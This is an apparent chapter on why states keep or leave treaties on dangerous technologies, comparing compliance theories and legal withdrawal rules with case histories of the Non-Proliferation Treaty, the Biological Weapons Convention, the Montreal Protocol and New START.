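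### Whether deep agreements need enforcement

Most states seem to keep most of their treaties even though sanctions for breaking them are rare. Scholars of the managerial school conclude that states should treat breaches as problems to solve together, with better information and technical help, and worry less about punishment.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply that states choose which treaties to make. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the school orchestras. She attends concerts, counts the mistakes and finds no more than in a district that made no cuts. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, a high rate of compliance may mean only that governments avoid treaties they would be tempted to break.

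Downs and his co-authors call a treaty deep if it requires states to depart far from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty usually offers more to those who keep it, but it also makes cheating more tempting, and in their model the temptation grows faster. They illustrate this with two countries that start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of a two-period punishment is enough to support a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment can support a cut of only about 37%.

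The historical evidence from Downs and colleagues fits their argument fairly well. The SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union had little enforcement, but it also required little, since it allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. When governments agreed to much freer trade in the 1990s, they also made it harder for a losing state to block a ruling or the retaliation that might follow. Researchers have been able to test the argument since the World Trade Organization's appeals system stopped working in 2019. If Downs and colleagues are right, governments should have become less willing to obey the rulings that hurt them most.

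Arms control at the end of the Cold War is harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a whole class of weapons with no formal penalties for cheating. Downs and colleagues accept that some deep agreements need little enforcement, but they doubt that this one was as deep as it looks, because the Soviet system that had built the missiles soon disappeared. This is not fully convincing, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union broke up.

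Chayes and Chayes (1993) make the managerial case in *On Compliance*, which came out before this criticism and so does not answer it directly. They treat a general tendency to comply as an assumption that helps people design better treaties, and do not claim to have proved it. They point out that it would be hard to count how often states comply. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and it is unclear how to weigh the invasions against the years of peace.

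Chayes and Chayes think deliberate violations are uncommon. Treaty language is often ambiguous, so two governments can honestly disagree about what it allows. Other governments lack the ability to comply. A state that promises to cut sulphur dioxide by 30% has to change how power companies and drivers behave, which takes laws, money and competent officials. When the Soviet Union dissolved, some of its successors lacked the expertise to destroy the weapons it had promised to destroy, and sanctions would not have given them that expertise. Chayes and Chayes add that sanctions are expensive, hard to organize and of doubtful effect.

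They also accept part of what their critics would later argue, that states may refuse strict rules if they doubt others will comply, and may settle for a looser agreement. They see such an agreement as a possible first step towards something more serious, while their critics think its looseness explains why compliance looks so good.

Oil tankers show why the dispute is hard to settle. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea. Violators were hard to catch, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit or more. Governments then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, and almost all owners complied. The managerial school can argue that the new rule worked because inspectors could see the tanks. Downs and colleagues emphasize that ports could now detain a ship that broke the rule, which cost its operator about $20,000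 a day. Detection and punishment improved together, so we can't tell from this case how much either would have achieved alone.

Barrett thinks that both sides overlook the difference between breaking a treaty and refusing to join it. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that every state keeps every treaty it signs. Even then, the treaty in the 20-state example has only four members, because international law does not require a state to join. He also argues that a treaty that can keep its members from leaving needs little further enforcement. The worst a member can do by cheating is act as if it had left, so whatever deters it from leaving will also deter it from cheating.

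That argument assumes everyone can see what each state does. A state that openly leaves an arms treaty warns its rivals, who can then start building. If the state stays in and builds secretly, its rivals may continue to hold back, and it can gain more than it would by leaving. Enforcement therefore remains a separate problem for technologies that states can develop secretly.

The better policy for treaties on dangerous technologies depends on why a state might fail to comply. A government that wants safe laboratories but lacks trained inspectors needs money and advice, and the threat of sanctions may only discourage it from reporting an accident. Technical help will not change the mind of a government that expects a large military advantage from a secret programme. Even reliable detection will deter such a government only if it expects its rivals to respond in a way that removes the advantage.

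## Why a treaty binds after interests change

Suppose two powers agree not to develop a dangerous technology because each fears an accident. Five years later, engineers in one of them find a much faster way to build it, and their government no longer wants to be bound by the treaty. Hume tied the strength of a treaty's obligation to the treaty's usefulness, which seems to imply that this government's obligation has ended. This is the main objection to founding treaties on interests, since a promise should bind a state even when the state no longer wants to keep it.

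The objection is mostly wrong as a claim about the law. It is harder to answer as a claim about what the government ought to do or will do.

### What the law allows

Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires parties to perform a treaty in good faith and makes no exception for a party that has stopped benefiting. Lawyers call this rule *pacta sunt servanda*, or "agreements must be kept". Under Article 54, a state may leave if all the other parties agree or if the treaty provides a way out, as many arms treaties do. The 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles let the United States or the Soviet Union withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. The United States gave notice in December 2001 because it wanted to build defences that the treaty banned, and its withdrawal took effect six months later.

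Much of the objection holds for a clause like this, because each government decides for itself what its supreme interests are. A state whose interests change can therefore leave the treaty, but only after a delay that gives the other parties warning.

If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention lets a state leave only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it, and the state must give twelve months' notice. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no such clause, and the UN Secretary-General replied that withdrawal required the agreement of every other party. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was easier for North Korea to leave because it has a withdrawal clause, much like the one in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Under Article 55, a treaty does not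 end merely because departures leave it with fewer parties than it needed to enter into force, so the remaining states must keep performing it or withdraw themselves.

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers material breach, which means wrongly repudiating a treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. If one state in a two-state treaty commits such a breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. In a treaty with more parties, the others may end it if they all agree. Any one of them may also suspend its own duties if the breach radically changes every party's position, as secret rearmament might under a disarmament treaty. Only the innocent parties have these rights, so a government cannot break a treaty it has come to dislike and cite its own breach as a reason to leave.

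The law comes closest to accepting the objection in Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers fundamental changes of circumstances. A state may invoke a change to leave a treaty only if the parties did not foresee it, if the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms the duties still to be performed. Courts apply these conditions strictly. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary later abandoned the work, citing the end of communist rule, the project's poorer economic prospects and new knowledge about the environment. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that none of these changes had released Hungary from the treaty.

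The two powers' treaty would probably survive Article 62 as well. The new discovery makes the ban less attractive to one party but does not change the duty to refrain from building the technology. A government would have a better argument if a treaty required it to license every computer above a certain power and ordinary phones later passed that limit. Even then, the other parties could reply that everyone had expected computers to improve.

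### Modus vivendi and overlapping consensus

The philosopher John Rawls doubted that agreements based on interests last. In his 1987 article *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, he called such an agreement a modus vivendi, "dependent on a fortuitous conjunction of contingencies". His example was a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. Each makes sure that neither would gain by breaking the treaty, but each is also ready to pursue its aims at the other's expense if conditions change. Religious toleration in sixteenth-century Europe was similar. Catholics and Protestants both thought a ruler should uphold the true faith, so toleration would have ended once either side became strong enough to do without it.

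In an overlapping consensus, people with different religions or philosophies accept the same principles of justice, each for moral reasons found in their own outlook. A Catholic and an atheist may both believe that the state should not force anyone's conscience. They would still believe this if either group became much larger, so their agreement does not depend on the balance of power.

A modus vivendi and an overlapping consensus should fare differently when one party to a treaty gains a technological lead. In the race between two powers described earlier, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, a power that raced alone gained 10 from the competition and lost 20 from the risk, so it preferred to hold back. If a breakthrough raises the competitive gain to 30, racing alone is worth +10. A modus vivendi should then collapse, perhaps before the leader has acted, because its rival can see that the leader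 may race and has reason to resume its own programme. Under an overlapping consensus, the leader would keep the ban because it still thought the ban was right, although a large enough gain might tempt it to race.

Rawls was writing about citizens of one democracy, who usually share more moral principles than rival powers do. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he extended his theory to relations between societies, but only those that were liberal or that he considered "decent". A treaty on a dangerous technology may need the consent of a government that is neither.

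His pessimism about interests also has critics. Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, argues that self-interested citizens can sustain a democracy even as power shifts between them. She relies on formal models of self-enforcing democracy, such as the political scientist Adam Przeworski's, in which a party that loses an election accepts the result because it may win the next one, while a rebellion would be damaging and might fail. The winner has a similar reason to be moderate, since it may soon be in opposition.

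Some treaties work the same way. A country that wins a trade dispute this year may lose one next year, so it has reason to protect the system whether it wins or loses. However, Basu's argument is about democracies, and it depends on the stronger side expecting to need the rules again. A permanent lead in a powerful technology would remove that expectation.

### Pavel's dynamic coordination

Carmen Pavel, a political philosopher at King's College London, argues in *Hume's Dynamic Coordination and International Law* (2021) that cooperation can change what states take their interests to be. Pavel draws on Hume's explanation of how law can develop without a government, and made the same case in her book *Law Beyond the State*.

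States begin with simple conventions that suit everyone. In the Governance Podcast's *Sovereignty and International Law*, Pavel gives the example of ancient rules against killing another state's envoys, even when they bring bad news. Mayerfeld's review of the book, *Law Beyond the State* (2023), explains that keeping these conventions builds trust, which makes further cooperation possible. States can then try harder things, such as regulating trade or dividing up air routes. This leads to more complicated disputes, so they write more exact rules and develop ways to settle them. Eventually, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *A Moral Defense of Robust International Law*, which introduced a symposium on the book, states come to support the system of cooperation itself. They then comply even when a particular rule goes against their interest.

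A state might gain 4 units of benefit by breaking a fishing treaty but lose 1 unit a year because other governments trust it less in all their dealings. Over ten years it would lose 10 units, so it has a selfish reason to keep a treaty that is no longer useful in itself. If breaking the treaty gained it 50 units, the same loss of trust would not be enough reason to keep it.

The philosopher Kristen Hessler doubts that this process can justify an obligation. In *Why Not Kant?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2021), she notes that Hume explains both law and justice as conventions that developed because they were useful. His theory can explain how states came to feel that they must follow a rule, but it is less clear that it can establish whether they should. Hessler adds that it favours whatever rules have survived and cannot treat individuals as having moral claims of their own, which Pavel wants the law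 to protect. In her reply, Pavel accepted that Hume should not be the only resource for judging international law. Dynamic coordination is therefore more useful as an explanation of why states keep treaties than as a complete account of why they ought to.

Realists offer a rival explanation, which the philosopher David Lefkowitz sets out in Völkerrechtsblog's *Is a Global Constitutional Order Possible, or Even Desirable?* (2021). They can predict that no government will knowingly take a serious risk with its survival for the sake of law, and that one which does so by mistake will change course when it notices. This prediction doesn't require them to claim that states ought to value survival above everything else. Pavel replies that survival is a reason to want law, since each state is safer when rules restrain the others. That is convincing for most states but less so for one that can protect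 itself, and Pavel suspects that American realists underrate law partly because their country is so powerful.

Other critics question Pavel's view of states. Zysset, in *On Pavel's Division of Labor* (2021), thinks that comparing states with individuals can hide how real institutions already balance national and international authority. The European Court of Human Rights, for instance, has the final say on its convention but leaves governments some discretion in applying it. Kostia Gorobets, a legal philosopher, argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *Doing Away with Hobbes* (2021) that Pavel does not challenge the idea that states first exist without norms and then choose to accept some. In his view, norms are part of what makes them states. This is a fair criticism of the idea that all obligation starts from interest, but a government could accept it and still ask why it should keep a particular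 treaty.

Some of the best evidence against dynamic coordination comes from Pavel's later work. *The ethics of state consent to international law* (Pavel, 2025) describes how Canada narrowed its acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction to exclude certain fishing disputes, then two days later adopted a law allowing it to board Spanish and Portuguese vessels in international waters. The Philippines left the International Criminal Court in 2019, when its leader faced an investigation. Both countries had cooperated with others for decades, but their interest in the system did not keep them under a court's authority once it became inconvenient.

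Pavel concludes that the law should depend less on consent. Drawing on Kant, she argues that without common rules, states will disagree about their rights, the strong will impose their own interpretations, and no state will be sure that others will show restraint. King's College London's *International law 'failing to protect national sovereignty'* (2025) summarizes her remedy, a revised Vienna Convention with some duties that states cannot refuse and majority votes on matters such as climate change and the use of force. This might hold a state to a rule after its interests changed. But the most powerful states, which have the least to gain from the new convention, would have to accept it first.

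### Follesdal's principle of non-manipulation

A different answer starts from what a state has led others to do. Follesdal (2022), in *The Significance of State Consent for the Legitimate Authority of Customary International Law*, asks why consent binds a state at all. Consent cannot rest on consent "all the way down", because even if states agreed in the Vienna Convention to keep their agreements, we can still ask why that agreement binds them.

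Follesdal considers a principle of fair play, under which a state that has benefited from others' compliance must do its part. He rejects it as the main explanation because a treaty seems to bind a state before the state has benefited. Fair play also fails to explain why fraud or coercion can cancel the duty. He prefers a principle of non-manipulation, developed from the work of H. L. A. Hart, Neil MacCormick and T. M. Scanlon. This principle holds that if we deliberately lead others to form expectations about our conduct, we should not then frustrate those expectations.

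In the opening example, each power signed the treaty so that the other would stop its programme. Suppose the rival dismissed its engineers and closed its laboratories because it believed the promise. If the leading power now races ahead, it exploits a weakness that its own promise created. A change in its interests is no excuse, because it made the promise to assure the rival that it would not act on such a change.

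The principle has limits. For instance, a state has no duty to honour expectations that it will be complicit in torture. Follesdal also allows that drastic and unexpected changes may sometimes excuse a state, but he wants to restrict this exception carefully because governments could abuse it if they judged their own cases.

Another limit comes from withdrawal clauses. If a treaty allows either side to leave on six months' notice, the rival can reasonably expect that notice, but not permanent restraint. A state that openly uses the clause may disappoint its rival without manipulating it. The principle counts much more strongly against a state that stays in the treaty and cheats in secret.

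This is a good answer to the objection, but it does not rest on interests alone, because a government that sees nothing wrong in exploiting trust will not accept it. The value it requires is modest, though, since two governments can agree that it is wrong to trick someone into disarming while disagreeing about democracy, religion and human rights.

### Brunnée and Toope's practice of legality

The Canadian international lawyers Jutta Brunnée and Stephen Toope also try to explain obligation without requiring states to share many values. In *Legitimacy and Legality in International Law* (2010), they argue that signing a rule is not enough to create a real sense of obligation. States need some shared understanding of what the rule is for, and the rule should meet standards that the legal philosopher Lon Fuller set out for law in general, such as being public, clear, consistent, possible to obey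 and not changed too often. States also have to keep applying the rule in a way that respects those standards, which Brunnée and Toope call a practice of legality.

Under a treaty on dangerous pathogens, this practice might consist of scientists reporting their experiments, inspectors asking questions, and governments giving legal reasons when they disagree. A government that wanted to start a banned experiment, having decided that the treaty no longer served its interests, would still have to explain itself to people, including its own officials, who were used to treating the rule as law. It might go ahead anyway, but having to do this would make it harder.

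The theory explains why an old and active treaty can survive a change of interests that would destroy a new one. But if obligation depends on continuing practice, a powerful state can weaken it by repeatedly ignoring a rule without much protest from others. Non-manipulation does not have this problem, because later breaches do not undo the reliance that a promise invited.

### Agreeing on a rule for different reasons

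States can also agree on a rule without agreeing on why they want it. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described such agreements in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). People can adopt a law protecting endangered species even if some think we have duties to nature, others want stable ecosystems, and others think an obscure plant might yield a medicine. Rawls looked for agreement on abstract principles of justice, whereas Sunstein thought it was often easier to agree on particular rules and outcomes.

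A treaty can last longer when a government has several reasons to support it. Suppose a government backs a ban on dangerous experiments because its doctors fear an outbreak, its generals fear a foreign weapon and its voters think the work is wrong. Safer laboratories would remove only the first reason. But the state whose consent matters must have these reasons itself. If the only state able to run the experiments joined just because it feared an accident, other governments' moral convictions will not keep it in the treaty once that fear is gone.

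Parties that accepted a rule for different reasons disagree again when they have to interpret it, as with the ban on autonomous weapons described earlier. New technology also produces cases that the parties never discussed. It might be unclear, for example, whether a ban on making a virus covers a computer model detailed enough to show someone how to make it. A party worried about weapons would want the ban to cover the model, while a party worried about laboratory leaks might see no reason for it to.

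Amending a treaty is harder still. Suppose a treaty allows each country two laboratories for research on a dangerous pathogen, and better equipment then makes leaks very unlikely. The states that feared leaks may want to allow ten laboratories, while those that feared weapons want to keep the limit at two. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it (Article 40 of the Vienna Convention), so the disagreement could leave different states under different limits. A treaty on a fast-changing technology will need many such decisions, so its drafters should agree on at least some of its purposes, even if they leave the deeper reasons for them open.

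### A state close to a decisive advantage

The hardest case is a state close to a decisive advantage, a lead so great that it could impose its will on other states and would no longer need their cooperation. Pavel's dynamic coordination would probably fail here, because a state has little interest in a system of rules it can do without. Coordination could still work earlier, when the state is unsure that its lead will last or still depends on other countries for essential materials. An established practice of legality might slow the state down, particularly if its own officials objected, but a recent treaty would have had little time to create one. Having states support the same rule for different reasons would help only if at least one of the leading state's reasons had nothing to do with the balance of power.

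Non-manipulation would be most convincing as an account of what the state owes the others. If they stopped their programmes because it promised to stop too, their restraint may have helped it get ahead. The more vulnerable they are, the worse it would be to take advantage of them. But the principle gives them no way to make the state comply, and a government that expects to dominate everyone else may not care that their complaint is justified.

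The other states are safer if they can respond before the departing state's advantage becomes decisive. The treaty usually still binds them during the notice period, so a longer period gives them more time only for what the treaty permits, such as preparing defences or organizing sanctions. A clause could instead free them to resume their own programmes as soon as one state gives notice. That might deter a state with a small lead from leaving, but if it left anyway, the race would be more dangerous. The clause would not deter a state whose rivals could no longer catch up.

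## Technology treaties that rested mainly on shared interests

Shared interests led states that agreed on little else to make treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Their results differ greatly. The nuclear treaty has probably helped to keep the number of nuclear-armed states low, the biological treaty failed to stop the largest germ-weapons programme in history, and the ozone treaty has almost eliminated the chemicals it first covered.

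### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both had large nuclear arsenals and wanted few other countries to have them. The Soviet Union, which Germany had invaded in 1941, was most afraid of a West German bomb. The United States came to worry most about China but was also uneasy about its West German ally. President Kennedy told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that Germany was his "particular concern", according to the Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, made both governments fear that each new nuclear state would push its neighbours to follow.

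The main obstacle to a treaty was an American plan for a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries, probably including West Germany. According to McDonnell's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), Washington gave up the fleet, and Moscow stopped objecting to the American nuclear weapons already stationed in allied countries, provided that the Americans kept custody of them. In October 1966 Gromyko made it clear that his government would pursue a treaty despite the war in Vietnam, where Moscow was arming the Americans' opponents. The text that the two governments settled a month later became Article I almost word for word. Alberque (2017) also finds that they wrote Articles I and II in close cooperation so that NATO's existing arrangements would be compatible with them.

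McDonnell thinks rivals can cooperate on nuclear risks when neither expects to gain on the other, both take a long view, and cheating is hard to hide. The 1966 deal met all three conditions. It mostly confirmed what NATO was already doing, and Moscow would have noticed a NATO fleet. An earlier attempt at restraint by the same two powers went worse. They stopped nuclear tests in 1958, but new data soon suggested underground tests would be easier to conceal than American scientists had thought. Washington asked for many inspections, Moscow refused them, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961.

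The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2015) describe the superpowers' part in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as collusion. In their theory, the two could coerce a few states into compliance only because most others complied willingly. They trace the collusion to the trouble that new nuclear states had caused within each alliance. In a review published by ISSF, the historian Leopoldo Nuti gives more weight to Soviet fears about West Germany. On either account, the superpowers cooperated to protect themselves, which didn't require them to agree about communism.

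The nuclear states still needed the consent of the states without nuclear weapons, because nobody could force those states to give up the right to build them (Carnegie Endowment, 2010). The non-nuclear states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear energy and got a promise that the nuclear states would negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Mexico pressed for better terms, including a duty on states with nuclear expertise to help others use it peacefully (State Department, *The Mexican Amendments*).

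The non-nuclear states also benefited from each other's membership, because a country needs a bomb less if its neighbours have promised not to build one. The same logic kept some states out. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), Pakistan would not join without India, and neither Argentina nor Chile would join without Brazil. India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, wanted to keep her options open because of China and Pakistan. Argentina, Brazil and Chile joined in the 1990s, but India and Pakistan never did.

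Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that material from civilian plants doesn't go into weapons. The arrangement took more than a year to negotiate, partly because the members of Euratom, the European nuclear energy body, were satisfied with their own inspections. Before the treaty opened for signature, a State Department analyst pointed out that a state could legally learn to make weapons-grade material, leave the treaty and then quickly build a bomb.

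North Korea did something close to this, although it broke the rules first. In the early 1990s inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. In December 2002 it cut the agency's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled its inspectors, as *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) recounts. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed that it had served nearly all of this period before suspending an earlier withdrawal. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

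Inspections gave warning of North Korea's programme, but the other parties didn't agree on a response strong enough to change its government's mind, and the Security Council took no action when it withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty offered little to a government that saw a bomb as its best protection.

North Korea is still an exception. The Carnegie Endowment described it in 2010 as the only state to have developed nuclear weapons despite a treaty obligation not to. In the mid-1960s, American intelligence thought that as many as 15 countries had reasons to want the bomb. Only five more states have built one since then, and one, South Africa, gave its weapons up. The treaty may not be the only reason. The political scientist Etel Solingen, cited by the National Security Archive, argues that leaders' concern for their political survival at home may have mattered more than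 international constraints. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation. Both could be right, since a leader who wants foreign trade and investment has more reason to keep a treaty that other countries care about.

### Disarmament and the 2026 review conference

Many non-nuclear states have complained for decades that the nuclear states did not keep their side of the bargain. In 1968 Italian officials already resented what they called "second-class status". The disarmament promise requires negotiations but sets no deadlines or numerical targets. Some of the dissatisfied states have since negotiated a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright.

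The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet about every five years to review it. In May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), an important reason was a sentence in the draft saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on a reference to Iran. Iran rejected this and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

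The five nuclear states that the treaty recognises disagreed bitterly in public, but they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists passages that delegates dropped or weakened, including ones on no first use of nuclear weapons, a successor to New START and a halt to producing bomb material. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both this resistance and the war with Iran for the conference's failure. The five did not get everything they wanted, as most other states defeated an American attempt to delete support for the nuclear test ban.

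The interest-based account would lead us to expect roughly this. The nuclear states still share an interest in stopping others from getting nuclear weapons and in keeping their own. A common interest among the most powerful parties can sustain a bargain that many of the others think is unfair.

The treaty still binds its 191 parties despite the failed conference. But Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear states that if they ignored their own promises, they should not assume others would keep theirs. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026) found in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation* that the parties were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The attacks on Iran may damage the treaty more than the conference's failure to produce a document. A government that compares Iran, which remained in the treaty,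 with North Korea, which left and built a bomb, could decide that membership makes it less safe.

Values affect this treaty mostly through states' sense of fairness. States that think the bargain is unjust may refuse stricter inspections even when these would benefit them. Governments may also avoid nuclear weapons partly because the treaty has made them disreputable, though this motive is hard to separate from fear of sanctions.

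### The Biological Weapons Convention

In November 1969, before there was a treaty against biological weapons, President Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He asked for nothing in return. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to keep the means to retaliate in kind, but germs act slowly, the wind can carry them back towards the troops who release them, and the United States could answer an attack with nuclear weapons.

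Nixon gave up biological weapons even though American trials in the Pacific during the 1960s had suggested that they could be effective over very large areas. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, thought this was a reason to stop. Biological weapons cost far less than nuclear ones, so by perfecting them the United States would have shown poorer countries how to threaten American cities. It had more to lose if such weapons spread than it could gain by having them.

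The Soviet Union had wanted to deal with chemical and biological weapons together, but in 1971 it accepted a British proposal to ban biological weapons first. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its parties may not develop, produce or stockpile biological agents unless the types and quantities suit peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines. In return for giving up these weapons, each party got little more than the others' agreement to do the same and a promise to cooperate on peaceful biology.

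The convention has no inspectors. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States and Britain could accept this because they had already decided to do without the weapons and thought Soviet cheating would not put them at much of a disadvantage. In the terms Downs and his colleagues use, the convention was shallow for the United States, which had already done what it required.

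Complying with the Biological Weapons Convention would have required the Soviet Union to change its behaviour substantially. Instead, around the time the convention came into force, the government greatly expanded a secret biological weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The West learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. Some of its former scientists have said that their superiors assumed the Americans were cheating too, and the convention gave neither side a way to check.

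A ban on biological weapons is unusually hard to verify. The same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and a state can destroy its stocks before inspectors arrive and grow more within weeks. From 1995 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare certain facilities and accept visits. The United States rejected it in July 2001. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose the secrets of drug companies and American biodefence work. The first argument may have been right, but the talks collapsed and left the convention with no system for verifying compliance.

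In 2022 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group on strengthening the convention, including through verification. They hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, but its mandate allows it to continue until the next review conference, due by 2027. The American position shifted somewhat in September 2025, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. In 2026 the convention still had no inspectors and no binding procedure for checking what its parties do.

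The preamble to the Biological Weapons Convention calls the use of germ weapons "repugnant to the conscience of mankind", but the superpowers' conduct offers little evidence that moral revulsion achieved what interests could not. The United States gave up its germ weapons, having concluded that they would harm its interests. The Soviet Union built them on an enormous scale, thinking that they might be useful and that nobody could catch it. Revulsion may have influenced Nixon, but his interests favored the same decision, so we can't tell how much difference it made.

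Revulsion did help in other ways. No government now admits to having biological weapons, whereas several openly defend their nuclear ones. A state that wants a germ-weapons programme has to hide it, which makes the programme more expensive and prevents the state from using it to threaten anyone. The state also has to rely on thousands of employees to keep quiet. Pasechnik reportedly defected because the work had come to horrify him, and he gave other governments information that the convention provided no way to collect.

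### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated what the United States would gain from controlling these gases, mostly through fewer cancer deaths. The figures below are in billions of 1985 dollars and cover effects up to the year 2165.

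| Policy | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States acts alone | 1,363 | 21 | 1,342 |
| Many countries act under the protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

Estimates over such a long period are very uncertain. But even if the agency had overstated the benefits of acting alone by a factor of ten, the true benefits would still have been more than six times the costs. The United States therefore had reason to cut its use of CFCs whatever other countries did, so it didn't face a prisoner's dilemma. It had a further reason to persuade them to do the same.

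The European Community, whose companies exported a lot of CFCs, resisted deep cuts. Poorer countries were also reluctant, because they had caused little of the damage and wanted cheap refrigerators. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 was a compromise under which richer countries would halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999 and poorer ones would get ten more years.

Industry support made it easier to tighten the limits. American producers had fought regulation for years, but by 1986 they expected controls at home and preferred an international limit that would also bind their foreign competitors. DuPont, the largest producer, had said that it could develop substitutes if there was a market for them. The protocol created this market, and in March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Companies that had invested in substitutes then had a commercial reason to support a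 ban on CFCs. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 richer countries moved their deadline to 1996.

The protocol also made it costly to stay out. Its parties stopped buying CFCs from non-parties, later stopped selling CFCs to them, and restricted trade with them in some products that contained CFCs. A country that stayed out and exported refrigerators or air-conditioned cars risked losing its best markets. As Barrett's theory would suggest, the threat was credible because the parties lost little by carrying it out. Each new member also shrank the market left to outsiders.

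In 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost for poorer countries of switching to substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund was generous, but it also served the interests of the countries that paid for it, because growing use of CFCs in China and India could have cancelled out the donors' own cuts.

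Governments report how much of each chemical they make and use, and a committee follows up when the figures show a breach. Russia and several other former Soviet states missed their deadlines in the 1990s. They received money to close or convert their factories and faced restrictions on exporting the chemicals. Scientists can also measure the gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and in 2019 they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell quickly.

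In 2009 the Montreal Protocol became the first UN environmental treaty that every state had joined. Its parties have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it originally covered, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

National interests explain most of the Montreal Protocol's history, although D'Aspremont counts it as serving a global interest. Values also played a part. Governments were willing to sign in 1987, before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and poorer countries argued that those who had done the damage should pay. But none of the main parties had to make a large sacrifice.

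Applying the usefulness test only once, at the start, would have been misleading. In 1987 a ban on CFCs would have failed the test for many countries. Five years later it passed for most of them, because the treaty had made substitutes cheaper, staying out of the treaty more expensive, and the switch affordable. If a proposed rule fails the test today, a weaker rule may therefore be a useful first step, provided it changes what states stand to gain.

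### The end of New START

Governments can also lose the shared interests that led them to make a treaty. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, according to Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). The two governments extended it once, in 2021, for the five years the treaty allowed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. According to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), Russia refused inspections and stopped exchanging data, although both governments said they still observed the limits.

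President Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to New START's limits for another year. President Trump preferred to seek a better deal that included China, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. China had about 600 warheads, and the Pentagon expected it to have 1,000 by 2030. Salon's *We're at risk of an arms race* (2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying that arms control without China was impossible. China refuses to join until the United States and Russia have cut their much larger arsenals, and Russia wants any wider treaty to cover Britain and France.

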